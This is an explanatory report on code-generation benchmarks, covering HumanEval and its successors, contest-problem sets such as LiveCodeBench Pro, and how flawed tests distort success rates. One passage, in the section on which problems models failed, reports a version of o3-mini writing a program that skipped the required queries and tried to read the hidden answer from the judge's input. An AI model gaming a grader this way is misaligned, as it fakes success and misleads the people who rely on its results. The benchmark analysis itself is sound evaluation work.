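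By 2024, HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. The reported scores were 92.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.0% for GPT-4o and 89.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With 164 problems, differences this small can easily be due to chance. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored eleven points below the smaller o4-mini, although o3 did better on OpenAI's tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science. OpenAI gives no reason for the gap, but a higher HumanEval score no longer meant a stronger model.

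HumanEval+ has since reached the same point. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports scores of 96.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 96.1% for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google. The difference is less than one problem. On contest problems published after both models were trained, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% and Gemma 4 31B solved 27.7%.

Kadam describes HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, as "legacy anchors to earlier work", meaning that researchers still run them mainly to compare new results with old ones. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review of ways to improve the quality of generated code, 85 used the original HumanEval and 19 used the extended versions.

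### What the problems cover

For *PythonSaga*, five postgraduate students with competitive programming experience labelled all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 random MBPP problems with the most important concept in each, chosen from a list of 38. Five basic concepts (mathematics, conditions and loops, simple data structures, variables, and built-in functions) accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs and linked lists, were not the main concept of any problem. By majority vote, the students rated 84.8% of HumanEval and 89.6% of the MBPP sample as easy, and only one HumanEval problem and no MBPP problems as hard.

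These labels are partly subjective, since all five students agreed on the difficulty of only about 40% of the problems in each set. Giving each problem a single concept also hides the other skills it needs. Still, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view of MBPP in a separate manual review, published in *MHPP*. They found that 77% of its problems were about mathematics or lists, and that most needed only simple arithmetic or a call to ready-made code in Python's standard library.

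Dai and colleagues then examined the errors that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder made on HumanEval and sorted the causes into seven types. Nearly 38% of HumanEval problems were either basic or mainly required familiarity with Python, and the models rarely failed them.

### Harder and broader sets

MHPP, which stands for Mostly Hard Python Problems, has 30 new problems for each of the seven types. Twelve people with a master's degree or doctorate in computer science wrote them. The average description has 168 words, compared with about 16 in MBPP, and the average problem has 14 tests. GPT-4o's results varied a good deal between the types:

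| Type | What makes the problem hard | GPT-4o, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | New concepts or rules that the solver must adopt | 60.1% |
| Commonsense | Everyday knowledge that the description leaves out | 58.8% |
| Codesense | Knowledge of particular Python packages | 58.2% |
| Distraction | A long description with irrelevant details | 52.9% |
| Complex | Many steps or constraints | 46.1% |
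| Cornercase | Unusual inputs that the description does not point out | 45.4% |
| Shortcut | A short solution that takes mathematical insight | 36.3% |

In one commonsense problem, two towns lie on a straight road with a company at each end. Some people from each town walk to the left company and the rest to the right, all at the same speed, and the function must count the encounters. Only people walking towards each other meet, so the answer is the number walking right from the left town times the number walking left from the right town. GPT-4 also counted pairs who walk away from each other. For the first example, its formula gives 54, but the answer given in the problem description is 12.

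Overall, GPT-4o solved 51.1% of MHPP, GPT-4 Turbo 45.1% and GPT-3.5 29.6%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo was 6.0 points, compared with 2.8 on HumanEval. Dai and colleagues give confidence intervals of about ±0.1 points, but they calculated them by resampling programs for the same 210 problems. Accounting for the choice of problems as well could widen the interval to nearly ±7 points, so the order of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo is less certain than it looks. The scores are low partly because the problem types came from a list of what models got wrong.

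The 185 problems in *PythonSaga* were harder still for the models of the time. GPT-4 solved 12.4% with one attempt and 33.1% with ten. *PythonSaga* covers all the listed concepts evenly and presents each problem as a short story, such as finding the longest stretch of parked cars with no repeated brand. A fifth of the problems were rated easy on the sites they came from, so with one attempt GPT-4 must have failed many of those too. The stories or the required input format may have caused some of these failures.

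Brahman and Mahoor (2026) designed *CodeEval* for breadth. It has 602 Python problems at beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, divided into 24 categories with at least 20 problems each. Several of the categories are missing from HumanEval, such as concurrency (running parts of a program at the same time). More than a third of the problems require the model to write a class, which combines data with the functions that work on it. One example is a list that raises an error when someone tries to add a duplicate.

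Brahman and Mahoor tested 15 models on CodeEval, none of them from 2026. GPT-4.1 did best with 90.5%, and all but two scored at least 74.0%. A program that passes one of two tests earns half a mark, so these are not strict success rates. The 13 better models all scored between 89% and 95% on beginner problems, but on advanced problems they ranged from 58.9% for the small Qwen3-4B to 82.8% for GPT-4.1. Concurrency and design patterns (standard ways of structuring a program) were the hardest topics. The difference between the beginner and intermediate levels was not statistically significant. CodeEval is therefore useful for finding out which parts of Python a model handles badly, but it leaves less room for improvement than MHPP, since even GPT-3.5 scored 80.0%.

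### What high and low scores show

If a model did not learn the answers in training, a HumanEval score near 100% shows that it will almost always write a short, self-contained Python function that passes the tests when given a clear description. The score is very weak evidence about longer or more difficult tasks, as Gemma's 27.7% on recent contest problems shows. It also cannot show which of two strong models is better.

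Low scores are more informative because the problems are easy. A model that often fails to turn one sentence into five lines of code is very unlikely to do well on contest problems. Low scores can also reveal differences in training. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6% of HumanEval, while a version of Codex with 300 million parameters, trained specifically on code, solved 13.2%.

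This is why the sets remain useful for small or experimental models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train models from scratch, uses both, as does *AnCoder* (2026), which tests a diffusion model, a type that refines a whole program over several passes. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 46.0% and 71.2% on the 378 problems of MBPP+. These scores separate the weakest model from the other three, which were within about five points of each other. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), a study of how models repair failed programs, uses models as small as 0.6 billion parameters because stronger ones leave too few failures to study.

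A very low score may also come from the way a model presents its answers. In the CodeEval results, Cohere's Command R+ scored 21.1% overall, with 50.2% on classes and 3.3% on functions. It also did worse on beginner problems than on advanced ones. A model that can write classes can surely write simple functions, so the testing program probably could not use its answers. A tester should read some of the failed programs before treating a low score as a lack of programming ability.

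## Contest problems from online judges

Contest problems still distinguished stronger language models from weaker ones after HumanEval no longer did. They are harder, and many come with a record of how thousands of human programmers did on them, which problems written to test models usually lack.

### How a contest problem differs from a short function

A HumanEval problem describes the task directly and gives the first line of the function. A contest problem requires a whole program that reads its input and prints the answer, and the contestant often has to work out the task from a story first. Here is an invented example in the style of an easy Codeforces or AtCoder problem.

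A merchant sails past n towns in a fixed order and knows the price of a barrel of oil in each. She may buy one barrel and sell it in a later town, or not trade at all. The program must find the most she can earn, for up to 200,000 towns, within two seconds.

Without the story, the task is to find the largest amount by which a number in a list exceeds an earlier one. If the prices are 7, 2, 9, 1 and 6, the answer is 7, from buying at 2 and selling at 9. Subtracting the lowest price from the highest gives 8, which is wrong because the 1 comes after the 9. If prices only fall, the answer is 0, and a program that overlooks this case may print a negative number.

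The obvious program compares every pair of towns. Five towns make 10 pairs, and n towns make n(n−1)/2, which grows with the square of n. For n = 200,000 that is 19,999,900,000 pairs. A program in a fast language such as C++ runs very roughly a billion simple steps per second, so it would need about 20 seconds, ten times the limit, and the judge would reject it as it does the slow program for *Missing Number*.

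A better program goes through the list once and stores the lowest price so far. At each town it subtracts that price from the current one and keeps the largest result. In the example it gets 9 − 2 = 7 at the third town and 6 − 1 = 5 at the fifth, so it prints 7. For 200,000 towns this takes 200,000 steps, or about a millisecond.

The problem's difficulty therefore depends heavily on the limit on n. With at most 2,000 towns, there would be about two million pairs, and the slow program would pass. Experienced contestants check the limits early because a limit of 200,000 usually rules out any method that examines every pair. HumanEval and MBPP problems include no such limits, so a slow but correct function normally counts as a success.

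Contest sites can also grade a problem by how contestants did on it instead of by its author's opinion. Codeforces rates each problem on the same scale as its contestants. As Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a contestant whose rating equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it. By the formula they use, a contestant rated 400 points lower would solve about one such problem in eleven. These ratings describe difficulty for people under time pressure, which may differ from difficulty for a model.

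Studies define "easy" and "hard" differently on this scale. Zheng and colleagues call a problem easy up to a rating of 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) starts its hard group at 1901. A problem rated 1950 is easy in the first study and hard in the second, so their success rates on "hard" problems are not comparable.

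### APPS and CodeContests

APPS came out in 2021, the same year as HumanEval. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected its 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and the practice site Codewars. They set aside half for training and split the rest into 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview-level and 1,000 competition-level problems. Descriptions average about 293 words, some 18 times as many as in MBPP. Testers run each program on stored tests on their own machines, and under the strict rule it has to pass them all.

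The first success rates were close to zero. Even after extra training on the other half of the collection, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview-level ones and none of the competition-level ones, or about 56 of 5,000 in total. GPT-3, which was far larger but was given only a few examples, solved about three. Scores this low distinguish models as poorly as scores near 100% do. Codex did better later that year, with 1,000 tries per problem.

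DeepMind built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). The set has 13,328 training problems, many of them from Codeforces, along with 117 for development and 165 for testing. All the test problems are newer than the training problems. Li and colleagues generated extra test cases by altering existing inputs, because too many wrong programs passed the original tests.

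AlphaCode generated up to 100,000 programs for each test problem but submitted only ten. To choose the ten, it first discarded every program that failed the sample tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. It then ran the rest on new inputs and grouped the programs that printed the same outputs, since these probably shared a method. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups.

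With this procedure, the largest version, which has 41 billion parameters, solved 29.6% of the test problems. It solved 16.4% when it wrote only 1,000 programs per problem, so a hundred times as much computation did not quite double the score. The procedure is stricter than pass@100,000 because the selection used no hidden tests and only ten programs were submitted to the judge. It is still far more lenient than later tests, which usually allow one attempt.

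### LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench in 2024 with 400 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They kept adding problems so that testers could score a model only on those published after its training cutoff. Version 6 has more than 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025, divided into easy, medium and hard. The model gets the problem statement and the sample tests, writes one program in Python, and succeeds if that program passes the hidden tests.

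The widest comparison under one set-up is the leaderboard *LiveCodeBench* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. It lists 143 runs, and some models appear both with and without extended reasoning. On 1 September 2026 the scores ranged from 9.92% to 90.52%.

| Model | Rank out of 143 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 90.52% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 21 | 86.61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 82.60% |
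| DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 70.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 118 | 49.63% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 124 | 43.44% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 139 | 26.42% |
| Jamba 1.6 Mini | 143 | 9.92% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024, solved more than 90% of the short function-writing problems in HumanEval but less than half of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. The two results may not be exactly comparable, because Vals AI may have tested slightly different versions of the models.

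Half of the runs now score above 80%, and 32 are within five points of the leader. GPT-5.6 Sol scores four points below the older GPT 5 Mini, which costs a sixteenth as much per input token. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error on about 1,000 problems is about 1.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens per problem (3,800 against 6,300), which may partly explain its lower score. The order of strong models in this table is a poor guide to which of them is the better programmer. Vals AI has archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

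According to Vals AI, models are nearly perfect on the easy problems, do well on the medium ones and struggle with the hard ones, but its page gives no figures for each level. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to a dozen programming languages, found the largest gaps between models on the hard problems. Models that are good at the medium problems tend to be good at the hard ones too, while some models that do well on the easy problems do badly on the medium and hard ones. Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tests, in which case no model could reach 100%.

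One response to saturation is to make the old problems harder. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used two of Google's Gemini models to write 90 variants of 66 medium and hard problems that strong models already solved. Filtering for quality and difficulty left 64, and adding 27 difficult originals made a set of 91. That set is small enough that the margins of error are wide again.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng and colleagues, whose team included medallists from international programming contests, wanted a harder test with better judging. By 25 April 2025 they had collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and IOI series and university contests. They left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. They captured each problem during the live contest, before anyone had posted a solution.

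The tests come from the contests. On Codeforces, experienced testers write awkward inputs until every wrong or slow program they can think of fails. Contestants can then "hack" an accepted program by supplying an input that breaks it, and Codeforces adds successful hacks to the final tests. The model's prompt includes the time and memory limits and an instruction to write C++.

The difficulty bands come from Codeforces ratings, and the medallists labelled the problems by topic. A world-class contestant typically solves an easy problem in about 15 minutes. A medium problem requires combining two or more known methods with some mathematical insight. More than 99.9% of participants, and sometimes all of them, fail to solve a hard problem.

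| Model, one attempt and no tools | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maximum reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |

All 20 models scored 0% on the hard problems, and the best of them, o4-mini, solved a little over half of the medium ones. The published percentages fit 71 easy and 71 medium problems, not the full 584, so o4-mini solved 38 medium problems, with a Wilson interval of 42% to 65%. The hard problems are so selective that a typical human contestant would also score 0% on them. The models' 0% therefore places them below the very best humans but is little evidence of how they compare with ordinary programmers.

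### What became of the 0%

Success rates later rose above 0%, although the first successes were few. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report on a small NVIDIA model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from two later periods, January to April 2025 (Q1) and April to July 2025 (Q2).

| Model | Easy, Q1 | Medium, Q1 | Hard, Q1 | Easy, Q2 | Medium, Q2 | Hard, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
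| GPT-5.2, high effort | 96.6% | 75.0% | 5.9% | 91.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 70.0% | 5.9% | 94.8% | 45.6% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.7% | 48.1% | 0% | 88.5% | 43.1% | 0% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 85.4% | 51.7% | 0% | 84.5% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 60.3% | 6.0% | 0% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 17 hard problems in Q1 and 13 in Q2, so GPT-5.2 solved one in Q1 and three in Q2, or four out of 30. The interval for its success rate is 5% to 30%. Gemini 3 Pro solved two. The problems had been online for months before these two models were released, so both may have been trained on some of them. Most open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored zero. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 0.7% on the Q1 problems, which works out to one accepted program in 136 attempts.

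Progress on the medium problems is much clearer. The best score on the same Q1 problems rose from 51.7% (o4-mini) to 75.0% (GPT-5.2), and the best score on the Q2 problems doubled from 29.8% to 59.6%.

The Q2 medium problems were harder for every model in the table. o4-mini's score dropped by 22 points, which memorised answers cannot explain because its training data ends in May 2024, before either period. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed that several models did worse in the most recent contests. They suggested that organisers may now be choosing problems that models handle badly, to stop contestants from using models to cheat. If so, a problem's difficulty rating for humans no longer indicates its difficulty for models in quite the same way as it did a few years ago.

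Later models have raised the overall score. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on LiveCodeBench Pro with the same set-up. Scores ranged from 17.6% for Nemotron-3-Nano to 83.8% for GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. The paper does not break these scores down by difficulty. Hard problems made up only 9% of the total in the two periods above, so a model could score 83.8% without solving any of them.

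A live contest provides stronger evidence. Ficek and colleagues ran a specially trained system on the IOI 2026 problems before their public release, and it scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. Like the human contestants, it could make up to 50 submissions per problem and learn from the scores. So the medallists' 2025 conclusion that expert humans still did better on the hardest problems no longer holds for the IOI. This result does not show that the system would solve most problems rated above 3000 in a single attempt.

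GLM 5.2 is another example of how unreliable a single score can be. It had the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in this comparison, but it scored 69.50% on Vals AI's run of the easier LiveCodeBench, where its predecessors GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 both scored over 80%. A model that solves 84% of the harder set can surely solve more than 70% of the easier one, so something about the Vals AI run probably lowered its score.

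Training on contest problems greatly improves success rates. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 of them, removed any that appeared in their tests, and had a stronger model write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training on these solutions raised Nemotron-3-Nano's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 70.7%. A further stage, which rewarded the model for each accepted program it wrote, added only 0.9 points. The model's size did not change, so its original score mostly reflected how little it had been trained on this kind of problem.

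### Which problems the models failed

Zheng and colleagues also examined which kinds of problems the models of 2025 got wrong. They could not compare raw success rates by topic, because some topics are harder than others. The model o4-mini solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a technique of moving two positions along a list, but only 37% of those on segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about stretches of a list. The segment-tree problems were harder, though, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After adjusting for difficulty, o4-mini was much stronger on segment trees.

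The medallists sorted the topics into three groups by what a solver mainly needs: knowledge, careful logic or a clever observation. *Substring 2*, an AtCoder problem, depends on knowledge. The solver must find the position where one string of zeros and ones, laid along another, has the fewest mismatches. Each string can be a million digits long, and comparing them digit by digit at every position can take 250 billion steps. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can count the mismatches at every position at once, mostly with ready-made code.

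Solving the Codeforces problem *Colouring Game* depends on observation. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same, but at least one of his cells must be blue. The first player who cannot move loses, and the program must determine the winner for rows of up to 500,000 cells.

If one colour has more cells, the player with that colour wins. If the counts are equal, the result depends on the lengths of the stretches in which the colours alternate. A solver can compute a value for each short length by brute force and notice that the values repeat every 34 steps from a length of about 100. The program fits in twenty lines, but it is hard to think of looking for the pattern.

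Models did best on topics that depend on knowledge or logic, such as segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller cases). Most models fell below a rating of 1500 on several topics that depend on observation, including game theory, greedy problems (where following a simple rule at each step gives the best overall result) and constructive problems (where the program has to build an object with given properties). Every model also did badly on problems with many special cases like the falling prices in the merchant example.

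The medallists compared the errors in 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with those in 125 from humans of similar rating. The model's submissions had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code, and they almost never crashed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models write reliable code but often choose the wrong method.

The comparison supports this only in part. Both groups contain 125 failures, so if a model makes few coding mistakes, a larger share of its failures must have other causes. These figures show that o3-mini had different weaknesses from humans with the same rating, but not that it was worse at finding methods. The model's programs also failed the sample in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' programs did. Humans can run the sample before submitting, but o3-mini could not run code.

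The models did especially badly on interactive problems, in which a program finds hidden information by querying the judge's program, as in a guessing game. o4-mini's rating dropped to around 1500 on these problems, compared with 2116 overall. Many of o3-mini's attempts ended in "Idleness Limit Exceeded", a verdict for programs that stop communicating, for example because they are waiting for input that never comes.

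One interactive problem from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship required a program to reconstruct a hidden expression by asking at most 500 questions. A version of o3-mini wrote a program that asked none. The program checked whether the input contained the hidden expression, as it does when contestants hack each other's solutions, and would have printed that expression as the answer. Otherwise, it printed a fixed guess. The model's explanation described the full solution as extremely challenging.

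Allowing ten attempts per problem helped a medium-effort version of o4-mini in some of the weak areas. Game theory, greedy problems and problems with many cases were among the five topics where it improved most. Zheng and colleagues think this is because a solver can often guess the key observation without proving it, so more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. The success rate on hard problems was still 0% with ten attempts.

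### Whether later models fail in the same way

The evidence on newer models is less detailed, but it mostly supports the same conclusion. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), models had to write an explanation of their method, called an editorial in programming contests, before writing any code. The strongest models wrote many more correct editorials than the others, though a large fraction of theirs were also wrong. For most models, especially open ones, the most common fault was a wrong algorithm. Claude models were an exception, with more of their editorials describing a method that was correct but too slow, the mistake that the limit of 200,000 towns in the merchant problem is meant to expose.

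## Passing the tests and being correct

ChatGPT once wrote an incorrect program that passes every HumanEval test for its problem. The program has to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. It sorts them correctly, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. Small whole numbers usually come out in order anyway, as they did in HumanEval's tests. But if both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. The example is from Liu, Xia and colleagues' *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which introduced HumanEval+.

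### What "correct" can mean

A program meets its specification if it gives a right answer, within the limits, for every input that the problem statement allows. A success rate is supposed to measure how often programs do this, but most problems have too many possible inputs to check. Testers instead run their own test suite or submit the program to the official judge, meaning the site or contest that the problem came from. Both methods test only some of the possible inputs, so either can accept an incorrect program.

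A wrong acceptance occurs when the tests pass an incorrect program, as in the shared-elements example, and a wrong rejection occurs when they fail a correct one. Suppose a program has to print an order in which a student can take some courses, given which courses require others. If history and algebra don't depend on each other, either can come first. Tests that accept only a stored order starting with algebra will fail a correct program that starts with history.

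Sometimes the specification itself is at fault. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) includes an audit of programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, which found eight whose written requirements did not make clear which inputs were allowed or which answer was right. Siddiq and colleagues found unclear sentences, spelling mistakes and badly formatted descriptions in nine sets of problems. Correcting the descriptions in HumanEval helped models write better Python but made no significant difference in Java.

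### How judging errors change a score

Suppose that a model writes 100 programs, 50 of them right, and that the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and all the right ones. The judge then accepts the 50 right programs and 10 wrong ones, so the model scores 60%. More generally, let p be the true success rate, f the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and g the share of right programs that they refuse. Right programs add p(1 − g) to the score and wrong ones add (1 − p)f, so

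measured rate = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

With f at 20% and g at zero, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 60%, but a true rate of 90% is measured as only 92%, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs that could pass the tests. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 32. In general, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g, provided that f and g are the same for both.

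Wrong rejection matters most for strong models. If g is 5%, even a perfect model scores only 95%.

A tester who knows f and g can calculate p as (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − g). For the 60% above, this gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 50%.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong is easy to confuse with f, the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose f is 20% and a model writes 100 programs. If 10 are right, the tests accept those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted programs are wrong. If 90 are right, the tests accept those 90 and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 2% of the accepted programs are wrong.

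### Wrong programs that pass

Li and colleagues measured this third figure in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. For each set of problems, they picked 50 that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. On APPS, 60% of the programs were wrong. On HumanEval, 30% were wrong, even though they had sampled only 200 programs per problem, compared with 10,000 on APPS.

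Their own contest problems started out no better, with 62% of accepted programs being wrong, so they made more tests by altering existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two letters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems in the development and test sets that still had too few tests. After these changes, 4% of accepted programs were wrong. That is two out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 13%. The new tests were much worse at catching slow programs, and 46% of accepted programs were either wrong or too slow.

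The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is that at least one wrong program passes the tests. Suppose that a model cannot solve a problem at all and that each of its wrong programs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. With one attempt, this hardly matters. With 1,000 attempts, at least one wrong program passes 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Pass@k then counts the problem as solved. Success rates from 2021 and 2022 that allowed thousands of attempts therefore depend far more on good tests than single-attempt scores do.

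Liu and colleagues developed a method called EvalPlus to measure how much weak tests had raised HumanEval scores. They showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and asked for difficult inputs, getting about 30 per problem. A program then repeatedly altered these according to their type, for instance by removing an item from a list or repeating part of a string, to produce about 1,000 more. For about half of the problems, they specified by hand which inputs were legal so that the program could discard the rest. A model's solution passed if its outputs matched those of a correct reference solution. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

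New reference solutions were needed because 18 of the 164 originals had defects. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One defective solution, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because it mixes "and" and "or" without the necessary brackets. None of the original tests had exposed this mistake.

Liu and colleagues rescored 26 models, and nearly all the scores fell. The last column below gives f for each model, calculated with HumanEval+ as the ground truth.

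| Model, one attempt | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that HumanEval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 39 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 60 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 58 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 54 |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 116 |
| GPT-J | 12.2% | 10.4% | 3 of 147 |

The original tests missed half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only 2% of GPT-J's. A weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's may fail only on rare ones. So f depends on the model as well as the test suite. Weak tests can therefore inflate a strong model's score the most, as they did here for the strongest model, although the formula predicts that they mostly inflate the scores of weak models.

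The models' ranking also changed. Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, two openly available models, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. They led by only six and two problems respectively, which could easily be chance.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made a version with about 16 tests per problem, mainly by keeping the inputs that had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set. But adding tests to a small set usually lowers scores. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark based on contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem grew.

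### Right programs that fail

Tests can often reject correct solutions, as they do in CodeContests, the problem set that AlphaCode used. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, ran the Python solutions listed as correct for 122 of the test problems, all those that had such solutions, on the problems' own tests. For 35 of the 122, at least one listed solution failed. One cause was that some problems have several right answers but only one was stored. On such a problem, a correct program passes only if it happens to print the stored answer, so extra attempts partly give the model more chances to guess it.

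In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also examined the training problems. They ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, on the stored tests of 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs.

Missing checkers explained part of this. The other main cause was illegal inputs, which break the rules in the problem statement. In the course example, an illegal input might list algebra and geometry as prerequisites of each other, so that no valid order exists. A correct program may crash or print nonsense on such an input, because its author relied on the rules. Of the 1.18 million tests that the AlphaCode team generated, only 67.1% were legal. Requiring 30 correct programs to agree did not keep illegal inputs out, since the programs can all print the same output for such an input.

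### How people make better tests

Contest organisers have long written small programs to help with testing, mainly generators, validators and checkers, and researchers now have language models write them.

A generator is a program that produces inputs. A language model can write small inputs directly, but no model can reliably write out a list of 200,000 numbers. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combined several kinds of input. A model wrote ten small inputs, then wrote programs that made random inputs within the allowed ranges. For problems with answers such as "yes" or "no", it wrote a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might nearly always give the same one. Finally, it described several flawed solutions and wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail.

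The last kind matters most for catching slow programs. In one of their examples, a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. The slow method walks from each point to the root separately. In a random tree with 200,000 points, a typical walk takes about a dozen steps, so the program finishes easily after a few million steps. If the points form a single chain, which random tests would almost never include, the walks take 20 billion steps in total.

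A validator is a program that checks whether an input is legal. In the course example, it would reject the input in which algebra and geometry require each other. Wang and colleagues had one language model write the generator and another write the validator, and sent any errors back to the first model until every input passed. Validators can have mistakes too, so Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, had a model write 10 legal inputs and 30 slightly illegal ones. They then had the model write three validators and kept the one that classified the most inputs correctly.

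The tests also need expected outputs. He et al. ran up to eight human solutions and kept a problem's tests only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. This requires that somebody has already solved the problem, which is true of most contest problems.

A checker decides whether an output is acceptable. For the course problem, it reads the requirements and the proposed order, and confirms that every course appears once and after the courses it needs. Other checkers allow small rounding errors or accept "YES" for "Yes". A study by He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed more than a direct comparison of text. The *AutoCode* team chose checkers the way it chose validators, using 40 trial cases to pick from three candidates. For interactive problems, it also made an interactor, the program that answers a contestant's queries. The model wrote slightly faulty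 versions of a correct solution, and the team picked the interactor that accepted the correct solution and rejected the largest number of faulty versions.

Time limits are harder to reproduce because they depend on the machine, the compiler and the programming language. A program that takes 1.9 seconds on the official judge passes a two-second limit, but it would fail on a computer that is 10% slower. A faster computer would accept programs that should fail. Local testers can at best copy the official conditions. For example, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same Windows compiler setup as Codeforces.

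### How good the better tests are

He and colleagues compared their tests with older ones, using the official judges or official tests to check whether programs were correct. They reported precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. On the hardest problems, for programs from a small model with 7 billion parameters, precision was 10.8% with the CodeContests tests, 17.8% with TACO, a set whose tests came directly from a language model, and 55.9% with the new tests. For the stronger GPT-4o, the figures were 57.7%, 63.3% and 82.4%.

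The new tests are clearly better for models' programs, but 44% of the small model's programs that passed them on the hardest problems were still wrong. For programs written by people, the new tests were slightly less precise on average than TACO's (79.1% against 81.5%), though they rejected far fewer correct programs. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers are more likely to write correct but slow programs, which large tests catch well. Slowness caused 30.0% of the models' failures and 14.9% of the humans'.

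*AutoCode* measured f and g directly by running 195,988 human submissions on five test suites. The submissions were 13 correct and 13 incorrect programs for each of 7,538 problems that appeared in several older collections. The last two columns apply the formula to the results.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Right programs refused (g) | Score of a perfect model | Score at a true 50% |
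|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 30.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 68.4% | 38.5% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 42.3% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 43.2% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% |

On all five suites, wrong rejection was the larger error. Even with the best tests, a perfect model would lose 14 points.

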